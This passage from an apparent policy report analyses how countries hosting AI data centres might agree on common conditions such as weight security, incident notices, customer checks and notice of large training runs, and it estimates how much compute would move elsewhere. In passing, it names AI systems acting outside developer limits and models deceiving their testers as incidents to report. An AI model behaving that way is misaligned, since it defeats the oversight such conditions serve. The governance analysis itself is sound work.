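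**Germany** has no binding AI rules of its own beyond EU law, and its safety institute has no enforcement powers. It signed the September call for mandatory testing, but its large industrial economy needs computing capacity, and new sites are slow to open. It relies on the United States for nuclear protection as well as chips. Its main aim is probably faster investment.

**The Nordic states** attract foreign customers with cheap power and cool weather. Sweden, Denmark and Finland apply the AI Act as EU members, while Norway and Iceland adopt most single-market law through the European Economic Area agreement. All five are in NATO, and their large AI sites run mainly on American chips. Their governments seem to put investment first in data-centre policy and safety oversight first in diplomacy, and these aims can conflict. Norway's prime minister, for instance, signed the September call while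 a Norwegian state agency was helping to finance the Narvik site that Microsoft uses.

### Rivalry inside the group

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) describes four approaches open to these countries: specialising in one part of the supply chain, aligning with a superpower, sharing sovereignty with others, or hedging between suppliers. South Korea's memory industry fits specialisation, and EU membership fits shared sovereignty. Britain is closest to aligning with a superpower, and Canada to hedging. Countries that follow different approaches can still agree on conditions, but their approaches affect how willing each would be to risk a quarrel with Washington.

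Competition for sites is the more immediate problem, and it is worst in Europe. There are only seven gigafactories for 27 EU members, and Brookings reports that the members are competing over where the computing will be, whose national champion will lead, who pays and who gets the jobs. The Commission could write the same conditions into all seven contracts, which would stop bidders from undercutting one another on them. This would not help with a project like Sines, because Microsoft needs no gigafactory grant there and can compare Portugal with Norway or Britain.

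Distance reduces the rivalry between some members, because a site in Norway is a poor substitute for one in Osaka when Japanese customers need quick responses. Distance matters much less for training, so the Nordic states compete with Canada as well as Portugal. An agreement between the EU, Britain and Norway would therefore remove much of the undercutting even if Japan and South Korea joined later.

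Japan and South Korea have a different problem, which is trust. In 2019 Japan restricted exports of chip-making chemicals to South Korea, and Korea responded by building up its own suppliers, as Liu recounts. Korean officials may hesitate to share details of sensitive sites with a government that has used the supply chain against them.

### Which conditions could pass

The table below marks each host's likely response to seven possible conditions, with a plus for support, a zero for indifference and a minus for resistance. The marks are judgements based on laws, spending and public statements, since none of these governments has taken a position on a joint text. The Commission has its own column because it can propose EU law, although national and local authorities grant the permits.

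| Condition | Britain | Canada | Japan | Korea | Commission | France | Germany | Nordics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure the site and model weights | + | + | + | + | + | + | 0 | 0 |
| Report serious incidents | + | + | 0 | 0 | + | + | + | + |
| Name the operator and largest customers | + | 0 | 0 | 0 | + | + | 0 | 0 |
| Give notice of very large training runs | 0 | 0 | 0 | + | + | 0 | 0 | 0 |
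| Have new models tested independently | − | 0 | − | 0 | 0 | − | 0 | + |
| Let the host suspend a site | 0 | − | − | − | 0 | − | − | − |
| Reserve capacity for local users | + | + | + | + | + | + | + | − |

A security condition gets wide support because it protects things the hosts already value. Britain has a security test in its Covenant, and the Commission's code of practice has a chapter on safety and security. Canada and France have developers whose model weights are worth stealing, and Japan and South Korea are paying for national models. Germany and the Nordic states gain less because they mostly host other countries' models, but the operators would bear the cost.

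The EU already makes incident reporting mandatory, and Britain is considering doing the same. Canada, Germany and four of the five Nordic states signed the September call, and France made reporting a priority in Paris. Japan and South Korea score zero because their existing arrangements are narrow, covering government systems in one country and financial firms in the other.

Naming customers in confidence would suit Britain, which already requests "relevant information" under its Covenant. France and the Commission would also learn how much supposedly European capacity serves American companies. For Canada, Japan and South Korea, the condition is easy to accept but meets no need they have expressed. Germany and the Nordic states might worry about putting customers off, though a confidential form is a small burden.

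South Korea and the Commission already use training thresholds, so they should welcome notice of large training runs. Britain prefers to settle such questions internationally, and Canada avoids new general duties. Most of the notices Japan received would concern projects it helps to fund. Germany would gain little beyond what EU law provides, and France would want to be sure that Mistral stayed below the threshold. The zero for the Nordic countries is the least certain, because remote sites with cheap power suit training and those countries have the most training work to lose.

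The hosts disagree about independent testing. Reynolds has rejected it for Britain, Japan has never imposed a binding duty on developers, and France was not on the September list of governments that called for it. Finland led that call and Norway signed it, which is why the Nordic countries have a plus. Canada, Germany and the Commission also signed, but Canada puts commercialisation first, Germany wants faster construction, and the Commission's law lets developers do the testing themselves. Korean law also relies on companies' assessments of themselves.

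A power to suspend sites gets six minuses because it would alarm the investors nearly every host is trying to attract. Britain gets a zero because it has proposed broad inspection powers but has also promised to help strategic sites. The Commission gets a zero because it can already withdraw a model from the market without suspending a site.

Seven of the eight want capacity for their own users. Britain has a Sovereign AI unit that invests in start-ups, France has Mistral, and Germany has manufacturers that need computing. Canada, Japan, South Korea and the Commission have the programmes already described. The Nordic states are the exception because they have few users of their own and earn their money from foreign customers. The most popular condition in the table therefore would not work as a common one, although members could still impose it nationally.

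If the coalition keeps only the conditions that somebody supports and nobody resists, four remain: security, incident reports, customer names and notice of large training runs. This result depends heavily on the zeros. Suppose each zero has an independent one-in-ten chance of hiding real resistance. Security and incident reports have two zeros each, so each has a 0.9², or 81%, chance of surviving. Customer names have five zeros, which gives 59%, and training notices have six, which gives 53%. The chance that all four survive is only 21%.

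A cautious coalition might therefore start with security and incident reports, but governments would not learn from either how large the training runs on their territory are, so a shared register would have nothing to record. The training notice deserves most of the negotiators' effort, and Korea's figure of 10²⁶ FLOP is probably easier to agree on than the EU's 10²⁵. Schwab and colleagues place the models of both France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere below the higher figure, so neither country would impose a new duty on its own leading developer.

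## Drafting a common minimum set of conditions

Several governments already offer data-centre developers help in return for commitments. The texts of these arrangements show what makes a condition enforceable, but they deal almost entirely with power, water, land and jobs. A coalition of host countries would have to add conditions on AI, worded so that a British regulator, a Japanese ministry and a Norwegian municipality could all apply them.

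### Existing models of conditional support

Under the Australian Government's *Expectations of data centres and AI infrastructure developers* (March 2026), companies that build or expand data centres should pay for new clean energy, save water, train local workers and offer computing time to Australian start-ups on favourable terms. These expectations are not legally binding, but federal regulators give priority to the proposals that best meet them, so a company that ignores them waits longer. Operators should also prepare for security threats and limit access to their sites, but the document does not cover testing AI models or how they behave.

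Applicants for Britain's AI Growth Zones must show at least 500 megawatts of power by 2030, 100 acres ready for building by 2028, enough water, a route to planning consent and local support, according to the UK government's *AI Growth Zones*. In *Data centres*, Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues (2026) count five zones so far, where data centres will get faster grid connections and cheaper electricity. Addleshaw Goddard's *Scotland's first AI growth zone* puts the saving in Scotland at up to £24 per megawatt-hour from April 2027. At that rate, a 500-megawatt site running at full load all year would save about £105 million (500 MW × 8,760 hours × £24). The criteria don't cover security, AI safety or how a site runs once its application is approved.

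The zone in north-east England also shows how a host can ask for conditions too late. According to *Zoned by the Applicants* (EuropeanPowell, 2026), ten large data centres there already had planning permission six months before ministers announced the zone. By then the government could still bargain with grid access and electricity prices, but no longer with their planning permission. The paper draws on a Spotlight on Corruption report that EuropeanPowell advised on.

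The mayors' pact of June 2026 does not bind companies. C40 Cities' *Mayors from around the world unite* (2026) lists 41 signatories, one more than press reports gave. Their demands, as Hajdari describes them, include building on abandoned or underused land, using renewable power with batteries, and capturing waste heat. Mayors can press for these conditions because they decide how land is used, as the City of Phoenix's *Mayors of Melbourne and Phoenix call for local leaders* points out. But C40 Cities accepts that mayors need national governments and companies to cooperate, and the pact does not cover AI safety.

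Australia may soon go further. In its consultation paper *Getting it right* (2026), the prime minister's department (PM&C) separates requirements for large data centres from conditions for AI training. International Business Times' *Australia Moves to Legislate Mandatory AI Infrastructure Standards* (2026) reports that the rules would cover commercial sites of 30 megawatts or more. Companies doing large-scale training would have to meet safety and security baselines and report certain AI incidents. This is the closest national model for what a coalition would need, but it is still a proposal. Legislation is expected only in 2027, according to Climate Control News' *2027 too little, too late* (2026).

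### One text for several legal systems

Host countries have different ways of making companies comply. Britain can withhold help with the grid, Japan can issue ministry guidance, and a German local authority can attach terms to a permit. The common text could let each member choose its own method, provided that a company loses something definite if it ignores a condition. Australia's expectations would meet this requirement because a company that ignores them loses its priority. Japanese guidance would meet it if a subsidy depended on compliance. The mayors' pact would not meet it until cities wrote the pact into their planning rules.

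A bill in Britain and a new law in Singapore are better models for the wording, because both set out legal duties. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was still before Parliament in early December 2026, would put data centres under Ofcom, the communications regulator. Singapore passed a Digital Infrastructure Bill on 7 October. *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules* (Lee, 2026) reports that about two-thirds of the country's 70 data centres will need a licence, with duties on security, recovery from disruption and incident notices. Both governments put the main duties in the bill and leave the detail to regulations and codes of practice. A coalition could similarly agree a short text with a technical annex that officials update. But it should not leave too much for later. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *UK Data Centre Covenant May Cloud Investment Decisions*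 warn that uncertainty about the Covenant's conditions could complicate developers' decisions.

The duties should be minimums that countries can exceed, so that the EU would not have to weaken its own law to join. But definitions, units and forms should be identical. If Canada counted chips and Norway counted megawatts, nobody could add up their figures, and a company in both countries would have to keep two sets of records.

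Power is a better test than chips or FLOP of which sites the conditions cover, because a meter can confirm it. According to the UK government's *Data centres*, the British bill would apply to sites of at least 1 megawatt, or at least 10 megawatts if a company runs the site only for its own needs. Singapore requires an energy efficiency licence from 3 megawatts and a security and resilience licence from 10. Both countries count only the power for computing equipment. A site that just meets the efficiency standard in Britain's Covenant uses 1.3 times that much power in total, so one with 100 megawatts of computing equipment would draw 130 megawatts from the grid.

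A coalition could derive its threshold from the size of training run it wants to know about. The power a site needs to finish a run of *C* FLOP in *t* seconds is

*P* = *C* × *w* / (*r* × *u* × *t*),

where *r* is the speed of one chip, *w* is the power it accounts for and *u* is the share of its capacity that the run uses. Take an H100-equivalent at 10¹⁵ operations per second and 1.2 kilowatts, used at 40% for 100 days. South Korea's 10²⁶ FLOP then requires about 35 megawatts, and the EU's 10²⁵ about 3.5. These figures happen to be close to Australia's 30 megawatts and Singapore's 3, although both governments seem to have had electricity in mind. Chips that did twice as much work per watt would halve them, so the annex would need regular revision.

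However, a site's capacity in megawatts is a poor guide to any particular training run. Phillips-Robins and colleagues consider 100 megawatts too small for frontier training, yet on the same assumptions such a site could complete 10²⁶ FLOP in 35 days. The conditions therefore need all three units. Megawatts would determine which sites are covered, and operators would declare their chips by number and model and give notice of any training run that reached a set FLOP figure.

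Each duty should fall on the company that already has the information needed to meet it. At Sines, Start Campus runs the building, Nscale installs the chips and Microsoft sells the computing time, possibly to a customer that trains a model. The British bill would put its data-centre duties on whoever provides the physical structure, with its power, cooling and security systems. A company like Start Campus can measure power use and secure the building but may not know whose model is running. Each company should also have to write the relevant duties into its contract with the next company in the chain.

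**New or existing sites.** Australia's expectations apply only to new and expanded sites, where the host has most to offer. At recent growth rates, capacity not yet installed will make up 84% of the world's AI compute in two years, so leaving out existing sites would miss less than it might seem. But a company can put new chips in an old building, so the text should treat that as an expansion. Existing sites could start with declarations and incident notices, which require no rebuilding. In Singapore's parliamentary debate, members asked whether the government would help upgrade older data centres, and other hosts should expect the same question about security upgrades.

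### The five conditions

**Installed compute.** The owner of the chips would declare their number and model before switching them on and every quarter after that, while the owner of the building would supply meter readings. Britain could probably add this requirement without another act of Parliament. Its bill requires operators to register basic contact details with Ofcom within three months of designation, and ministers could add further categories by secondary legislation. A false declaration would not match the meter readings. Nscale's figures for Loughton imply about 2.2 kilowatts per chip, so 20,000 such chips would draw 44 megawatts. If the site drew a steady 90 megawatts, the chip owner would have to explain the other 46.

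**Physical and cyber security.** The building's owner would control entry, and the chip operator would control its network and its administrators' access. Both would need defences in place before a developer loaded any model weights. The British bill requires "appropriate and proportionate" measures, which suits a national regulator that can issue a code, but regulators in eight countries could each interpret the phrase differently. The annex should therefore name a few specific results, for example that no single employee can export weights and that a cap on outgoing data makes copying a large file slow enough for someone to notice. Missing logs or failure to stop a test attack would reveal a breach, which might otherwise go unnoticed until a theft.

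**Checks on large customers.** Before service began, the company selling computing time would verify who a large customer is, who owns it and whether it will resell the capacity, and would tell the host in confidence. One-tenth of a 100-megawatt site is a reasonable threshold, since a customer with that share would need almost a year to reach 10²⁶ FLOP there. The host could check for missing names by comparing the chip-hours sold to named customers with the site's total. Operators in Britain will need good customer records anyway. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) explains that, after an incident, they would have to identify and inform the customers it had probably harmed.

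**Notice of serious incidents.** The British bill would give companies 24 hours from becoming aware of an incident to send a first notice, and 72 hours to send a fuller report. It also covers near misses at data centres. The coalition could copy these deadlines, but it would have to widen the definition of an incident, because the bill deals with threats to computer systems and interruptions of service, and an AI model can do something dangerous while every server works normally. A report of the same event from a victim or another host would expose concealment, and the company's logs would show when its staff first knew. A company could also avoid the deadline by not looking for incidents, so the conditions should require companies to monitor for them.

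Britain may be unable to share such notices with every member. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the government has promised to restrict international sharing under the bill to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. That would include Canada but leave out Japan and South Korea.

The developer would have to supply **evidence of safety testing before a large training run**. Because the new model would not exist yet, the developer could submit results from its most capable existing model, a schedule for testing the new one during training, and the test results that would lead it to pause the run. This condition is weaker than the independent testing that Britain has rejected, so countries are more likely to agree to it. A breach would be evident if a developer released a model too large to have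 come from any run it had declared.

Allied countries share some guidance on the quality of tests. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, sets out good practice for outside testers. The network's members include Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea, France and the EU. The paper notes that the EU's code of practice requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible. But the paper covers only automatically graded tests, mostly of what a model can do, and leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of AI agents and measurements of how a model tends to behave. It also gives no guidance on interpreting results, so a host could check that tests took place but would have no agreed pass mark.

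### A specimen for a 100-megawatt site

The following text applies these choices to a new site with 100 megawatts of computing equipment. The wording and figures are illustrative, and no government has proposed them.

1. The chip owner must declare the number and model of its AI chips to the host authority before switching them on, and update the declaration every quarter.
2. The building owner must send the authority monthly readings of the power used by computing equipment.
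3. The building owner must control and log entry to the site. The chip operator must control and log administrators' access and cap outgoing data. An outside firm must test these defences before the site opens and every year afterwards.
4. The cloud provider must verify the identity, ownership and country of any customer due to use a tenth or more of the chips in any month. It must give these details to the authority in confidence before service begins.
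5. The building owner, chip operator, cloud provider and developer must each monitor for serious incidents. They must notify the authority within 24 hours of learning of one and report fully within 72. Serious incidents include the theft of model weights, an AI system acting outside its developer's limits, and near misses of either kind.
6. A developer must give 30 days' notice of any training run that will use the site and exceed 10²⁶ FLOP across all locations. It must attach its latest safety test results, its plan for testing during the run and its criteria for pausing.
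7. The cloud provider must not assign chips to such a run until the developer produces the authority's receipt for the notice. The authority must issue the receipt within five working days of a complete notice. A receipt does not mean that the authority approves the model.
8. Each company must write these duties into its contracts with other companies that use the site.
9. The authority may fine a company that breaks a condition, and may withhold further grid capacity or public support. These conditions give it no power to shut down a running service.
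10. Intelligence work and classified government data are exempt, but other work at the same site is not.

The ninth clause reflects the hosts' probable resistance to a power of suspension. The tenth follows an exemption in the British bill, but limits it so that one defence contract could not exempt a whole campus.

### Clauses that depend on the model developer

The clauses on chips, meters and doors are the safest, because companies at the site control all of these. The testing clause is the most likely to fail, because a cloud provider cannot judge a developer's safety tests and may have no right to see them. The receipt avoids part of this problem, since the provider only has to check that a document exists. But the provider would still rely on the customer to say what the chips are for, and a customer could book them to answer users' queries and then use them to train a model. Weeks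 of constant full load would suggest training but would not prove it.

A developer could also do 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of a training run in Norway and the same amount in Portugal, and neither site's provider would see the run cross the threshold. If a company such as Google trained its own model on its own cloud, it would be both requesting the receipt and supplying it.

The incident clause has a similar weakness. An operator can detect an intrusion or strange network traffic, but evidence that a model has deceived its testers or helped someone commit a crime will usually be with the developer or a user, perhaps on another continent. EU law allows the EU to pursue a developer that sells its models in Europe. A host without such a law would depend on the contract between the developer and the cloud provider, which the provider may not want to enforce against a major customer.

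Customer checks would become less reliable with each resale, because the provider knows its direct customer but has to trust that customer's account of any later buyers. The security clause would work at the site itself, but developers keep copies of their weights elsewhere, and the host could do nothing about a theft from a less secure data centre abroad or from the developer's own offices.

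## Estimating how much compute would go elsewhere

No host coalition with common conditions exists, so nobody has measured how much compute would leave one because of them. A financial model of data centres and two decades of research on carbon pricing give a rough idea of the likely amount.

### Three forms of leakage

Compute goes elsewhere most visibly through new projects, for example when a company picks Texas over Norway before it has spent much money in either.

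In the second form, the chips stay where they are and the work moves over the network, which can happen fast. After Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centres in the Gulf in March 2026, Amazon urged customers there to move their workloads to Europe, the United States or Asia-Pacific, according to Brainstorm's *Strange new world* (2026). A company avoiding a siting condition would probably swap work between sites rather than leave chips idle. It could train its model in Texas and use the Norwegian chips to answer queries that Texas would otherwise have handled. Norway's chip count and meter readings would look the same, even though the training run it wanted to know about would be in Texas.

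In the third form, the investor stays but builds a smaller site. This is leakage only if the rest of the capacity goes abroad. If nobody builds it, the host loses investment but no other country gains any. A size threshold can cause a similar shift within a country. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) describes studies in which such thresholds pushed production towards firms too small for the rules to cover. A 30-megawatt threshold for data centres could lead developers to build 29-megawatt sites, unless the coalition counted neighbouring sites with the same owner as one.

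### What a delay costs

Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the value of their 100-megawatt site in Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Britain and the United States. The model adds up twelve years of cash flows and a final sale value of eight times average annual earnings, and discounts both at about 6% a year after inflation. They assumed the owner is a hyperscaler that pays from its own cash, rents out Nvidia's GB200 chips at an initial $10 an hour, keeps them 70% busy and replaces them every four years. The results average two cases, one in which the site waits for the grid and one in which it runs on gas generators until the grid connection is ready.

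On these assumptions, an American site is worth about $10 billion over its life. The table compares the modelled loss from a delay with a simpler calculation, which discounts that $10 billion at 6% for the length of the delay.

| Delay | Modelled loss | Share of value | Simple discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $178 million | 1.8% | $145 million |
| 6 months | $353 million | 3.5% | $287 million |
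| 1 year | $543 million | 5.4% | $566 million |
| 18 months | $877 million | 8.8% | $837 million |

The two columns are close, so most of the loss comes from receiving money later. The figures rise unevenly because the model discounts in whole years. A slightly longer delay can push a big chip purchase into the next year, which makes the delay look cheaper. The three-month figure may therefore be a little high.

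The model gives build times of 22 months for the UAE, 24 for the United States, 34 for Britain, 40 for South Korea and 42 for Germany. Building in Britain thus already takes ten months longer than in the United States, more than three times the delay from a condition that would add three months, yet companies still build there.

They do so partly because a site's value depends on revenue as well as costs. In the model, 5% more revenue raises a site's value by about 8.5%, so roughly 1% more revenue would make up for a three-month delay. The model assumes equal revenue in every country. When Phillips-Robins and colleagues checked this against cloud prices for an older generation of chips, prices in most of the countries were within 10% of one another, but South Korean prices were 23% higher, so a company might accept a good deal of paperwork to sell at those prices.

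The build times are the weakest part of the model. The researchers have moderate-to-high confidence in the American figure and moderate-to-low confidence in the others. The UAE estimate relies largely on one unfinished project, and GovAI's *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?* pointed out that nobody had yet built a site of 100 megawatts or more there. The build times are also measured only from when a project has its main permits, so they leave out the planning stage, when a host would impose many of its conditions. Delay would hurt a company such as Nscale, which borrows to build, more than a cash-rich hyperscaler. If Nscale's capital cost 10% a year, a one-year delay would reduce the present value of its returns by about 9%, using simple discounting.

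### A worked example

Suppose a coalition member's conditions delay a 100-megawatt site by three months. The example uses US delay costs because the detailed figures are for the United States. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say that results for other countries are similar.

The delay costs the operator $178 million, or 1.8% of the site's value. In the model, a UAE site is 3.5% ahead of an American one before any allowance for war. A coalition site that started level with the American one would therefore fall from 3.5% to 5.3% behind the UAE site. If audits and extra staff cost an assumed $5 million more a year, the operator would lose a further $42 million over twelve years, or 0.4%.

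Three months is a cautious assumption. Under the specimen conditions, companies could do most of the work during construction, and the authority would have to issue a training receipt within five working days. The outside security test is the most likely cause of delay because it has to happen when the site is nearly ready to open.

Suppose the host pairs its conditions with a fast track that saves a year. The site would then open nine months earlier than with neither. The gain is $365 million if we subtract the three-month loss from the one-year loss, or $448 million if we take the midpoint between the six-month and one-year losses. Both figures are more than 3.5% of the site's value, so the site would overtake the UAE. In the model's own results, the United States also moves from second place to first when American projects speed up by nine months.

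Promising to save a year is plausible, since Britain hopes its AI Growth Zones will bring grid connections forward by up to five years. But a fast track helps only if it adds grid capacity or removes a needless step. If it only moves one data centre up the queue, another project waits longer, so a host that promised every project priority would not speed any of them up. A country outside the coalition could also offer a fast track without conditions, which would again leave the coalition site 1.8% worse off than the site outside.

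### The likely destinations

The **United States** is the obvious place for compute to go, since most new AI compute already goes there. This makes leakage hard to prove, because a project that went to Texas might have gone there anyway. But American capacity is limited. Data centres can wait up to seven years for a grid connection in northern Virginia, and Brookings reports that some states are advancing bills to stop new construction and some counties have already banned it.

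After the UAE and the United States, the model ranks Finland third, Canada fourth and India fifth. Finland and Canada could both belong to the coalition, so some of the best alternatives to a British or German site would be under the same conditions. Some developers are reportedly leaving Germany's grid queue for Belgium, which would not be leakage if the coalition included the whole EU.

Before the war, the Gulf attracted American companies mainly by offering electricity and investment. The AI news site Transformer attributed a wave of deals in late 2024 to electricity shortages and slow approvals in the United States, and to Gulf governments with capital to invest. Lower costs were probably not the reason, since GovAI found that the total cost of a 100-megawatt site was similar in the two countries it compared, with cheaper energy in the United States.

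The attacks of 1 March 2026 damaged two Amazon sites in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon's UAE region has three groups of data centres that are meant to back one another up, and the attacks knocked out two of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. One estimate found that after fighting began, war insurance in the Gulf cost $5 million for $100 million of cover, nineteen times the earlier price.

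Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled two war scenarios. In a short war, a site opens six months late, construction costs other than computing equipment rise by 10%, and insurance costs 0.5% of invested capital a year. The UAE falls 1.7% behind the United States, almost the same as the 1.8% an American-style site loses to siting conditions. In a long war, with a one-year delay, a 20% rise in those construction costs and insurance at 1%, the UAE falls 7.8% behind. Insurers reportedly asked for much more than 1%, although a price set during an attack may not last and an owner might insure only part of a site.

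The war has changed Gulf plans but not ended them. In September, Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026) reported that work was continuing on a 5-gigawatt complex in Abu Dhabi and that the Saudi state-backed company Humain still planned more than 6 gigawatts. Days later, six people told Reuters that the UAE was quietly revising the Abu Dhabi project (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). Stan's *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (2026) explains that a network of smaller, hardened sites will replace the single campus. Such sites would be safer but would probably cost more and be less suited to very large training runs. Electricity could also limit these plans. Five gigawatts running all year would use about 44 terawatt-hours, more than 5% of what all the Gulf states generated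 in 2023.

**India** competes on tax, and Press Information Bureau's *Budget 2026–27 Sets the Stage for India as a Global Hub* (2026) sets out a tax holiday until the 2046–47 tax year. A foreign cloud company pays no Indian tax on income from its global services if it buys data-centre capacity from an Indian operator. It must serve Indian customers through an Indian reseller, which pays tax as usual. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that the holiday could save an eligible 100-megawatt site more than half a billion dollars, about three times the cost of a three-month delay. That could lift India above the United States in their ranking, although American companies would still owe US tax on their global profits.

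The first version of the scheme required the government to approve each foreign company and each data centre, and India could easily have attached conditions to those approvals. Prokerala's *Tax amendment bill a positive step for data centre ecosystem* (2026) reports that a bill before parliament in August would remove both approvals. The trade body Nasscom welcomed the change and had argued against using the scheme to impose investment or sourcing conditions. India therefore seems unlikely to copy the coalition's terms soon.

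Google, Microsoft and Amazon have committed $80.5 billion to Indian data centres, according to a broker's report covered in ANI's *India Emerges as Global Data Centre Hub* (2026). The report also warns of delays in connecting them to power. The Carnegie model assumes 39 months for an Indian site that waits for the grid, and the company Colt opened a data centre in Mumbai six years after buying the land.

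The evidence on **Southeast Asia** is thinner because the model includes no country there. Malaysia's main attraction is its short wait for a grid connection, which is under three years for a new data centre, compared with more than five around Tokyo and five to seven in Britain. For a company serving Japanese customers, the shorter wait could matter more than any siting condition. But Malaysia, like Brazil, can receive advanced chips only as US export licences allow, and Singapore is introducing its own security licences.

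### Which work can move

Whether a company can use these alternatives depends on what it wants the chips to do. The table gives a rough judgement for five kinds of work.

| Work | Ease of moving | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Training a large model | Easy before the run starts | Finding enough power and chips in one place |
| Long tasks with no user waiting | Easy | Spare capacity elsewhere |
| Chatbots and office software | Fairly easy | Customers' preference for local service |
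| Robots, vehicles and live translation | Hard | Delay over long distances |
| Health, bank and government records | Hard or illegal | Privacy and data laws |

Latency, the delay over a network, keeps less computing work in a host country than the host might hope. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say it is not a significant factor in most AI use today, though they expect it to matter more as robots and self-driving cars spread. Data laws restrict location more strictly, but they cover only certain records, and a site just large enough for local needs can usually satisfy them.

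Scarce power gives host countries some leverage even over training, which latency and data laws do little to keep in any particular place. A company that turns down a Norwegian site with electricity available next year needs another site that will be ready about as soon. If every suitable American site already has a tenant, the company's real alternative to Norway is to wait, and a one-year wait would cost three times as much as the three-month delay. Hosts would have less leverage if power became easier to find.

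### Evidence from carbon pricing

Carbon markets offer the closest measured comparison. A government caps emissions and makes companies hold permits for what they emit, which may give a factory a reason to move to a country without a cap. Researchers call the resulting rise in emissions abroad leakage, and calculate its rate by dividing that rise by the cut at home. If a policy cuts emissions by 100 tonnes at home and raises them by 27 tonnes abroad, the leakage rate is 27%.

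Chen and colleagues also found an average rate of 27% across 25 modelling studies, although individual estimates ranged from −8% to 90%. A negative rate means that emissions fell abroad too, for instance because cleaner technology spread. The rate compares two changes in emissions, not the share of an industry that moves, so it does not imply that 27% of data centres would leave.

The review also pooled studies of what companies actually did, after discarding those with a medium or high risk of bias.

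| Possible route for leakage | Studies pooled | Average effect | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| International trade in goods | 3 | 0.03 | −0.03 to 0.09 |
| Electricity trade between US states | 4 | 0.22 | −0.03 to 0.46 |
| Transfers of emissions within a company | 4 | 0.04 | −0.02 to 0.10 |
| Investment elsewhere | 4 | 1.07 | 0.54 to 1.59 |

Only the range for investment excludes zero. The studies measured investment in different ways, including counts of subsidiaries, so 1.07 indicates the direction of the effect but is not a leakage rate. The result is still a warning for hosts, because building a data centre is an investment decision. Many of the models behind the 27% average assumed that capital could not move at all.

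Even a small cost can affect investment. In China's pilot carbon markets, companies placed more subsidiaries outside the covered regions even though permits averaged about $5 a tonne. Studies of French and German firms found a stronger effect in industries that could move easily or needed less fixed capital. Data centres need a lot of capital, but about 80% of it goes on computing equipment that costs much the same everywhere, so developers are fairly free to choose another location before construction.

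The size of the effect in Europe is disputed. *Environmental policy and investment location* (D'Arcangelo and Galeotti, 2025) uses firm-level data to estimate how a country's carbon price changes the chance that a firm puts capacity there. An earlier version of the study, reviewed by Chen and colleagues, found investment leakage in polluting industries but a small effect overall. A VoxEU analysis that jointly compared changes across time, sectors and regions found that heavily emitting activity grew outside the EU as regulated industries inside it cut emissions.

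Studies may have found so little leakage in goods trade partly because the EU gave vulnerable industries free permits during the years most of them cover. The nearest equivalent for data centres is the fast track. A coalition that imposed conditions and offered nothing in return should expect more leakage than those studies found.

Wider membership also lowered leakage in the modelling studies, by about 4.7 percentage points for each additional 10 percentage points of world emissions covered. One study found that leakage through lost competitiveness would fall from 28% to 3% if China joined the EU's efforts. The equivalent for compute would be the United States joining. Nobody has tested whether the same relationship holds for compute. If it does, a coalition that grew from 7.5% to 12% of the world total would reduce its leakage rate by only about two percentage points.

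### A rough range

None of this evidence gives a leakage figure for siting conditions, but a simple formula shows what the figure would depend on:

*L* = *m* × *a* × *c* / *w*.

*L* is the share of the coalition's planned compute that leaves, and *m* is the share that could run elsewhere. *a* is the share of that movable compute for which another country has power ready in time. The conditions cost *c* per cent of a site's value. Companies value their chosen coalition site between zero and *w* per cent more than the best alternative outside the coalition, and they are spread evenly across that range, so the conditions change the decision for a fraction *c*/*w* of them.

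Suppose 60% of the planned compute could move, half of that has somewhere to go, and *w* is 10%. A gap of that size is plausible, since in the long-war scenario the UAE is 7.8% behind the United States and still ranks sixth of ten. Conditions that cost 1.8% would then drive away 5.4% of planned compute, or 54 megawatts from every gigawatt. If the companies could fit nearly all the work around construction, so that the cost fell to 0.5%, leakage would be 1.5%. If the cost stayed at 1.8% but the companies' choices were closer, with *w* at 5%, leakage would be almost 11%. For a coalition with 7.5% of the world's new compute, leakage of 5.4% is about 0.4% of the world total.

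For sites meant only for training, all the work could move, so the middle estimate rises to 9%. Swaps over the network, which need no new construction, would add to that. A company that preferred not to give notice could move a planned run from Norway to idle chips in Texas at little cost. The host could suspect this if nobody ever declared a run at a large site suited to training, but would need information from the company or the US government to confirm it.

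## Giving each host a reason to join and stay

Even if conditions drove away only a little investment, each host would have a reason to let the others impose them. If Norway and Britain keep records of large training runs, Portugal is a little safer whether or not it keeps any, and by keeping none it may also win projects that avoid Norway and Britain. Economists call this free-riding, or enjoying a shared benefit without contributing to it, and have studied it closely in climate policy and cartels.

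### Nordhaus's climate club

A country that cuts its emissions pays the whole cost but receives only part of the benefit, which weakens climate policy. In the simplest model in Nordhaus's *Climate Clubs* (2015), a country acting alone sets a carbon price equal to its share of the world economy times the worldwide damage from a tonne of emissions. If a tonne does $25 of damage, a country with a tenth of the world economy chooses a price of $2.50.

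Voluntary agreements improve on this only slightly. Two countries gain by agreeing on a higher carbon price, but each new member raises the agreed price further above what any of them would choose alone, so each saves more by leaving. Nordhaus found that no agreement among more than three identical countries would last. Ten such countries would form five pairs, and their carbon price would be a fifth of the efficient level.

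His solution is a club whose members agree on a minimum carbon price and put the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff does not depend on how much carbon went into the goods, because its purpose is to make countries join. The table gives his example of the choice facing the United States when other rich countries have already joined at a carbon price of $25 a tonne. The figures are annual, in 2011 dollars.

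| Tariff on outsiders | US gain if it joins | US gain if it stays out | Advantage of joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −$1.2 billion | $7.0 billion | −$8.2 billion |
| 4% | $35.5 billion | −$8.6 billion | $44.1 billion |

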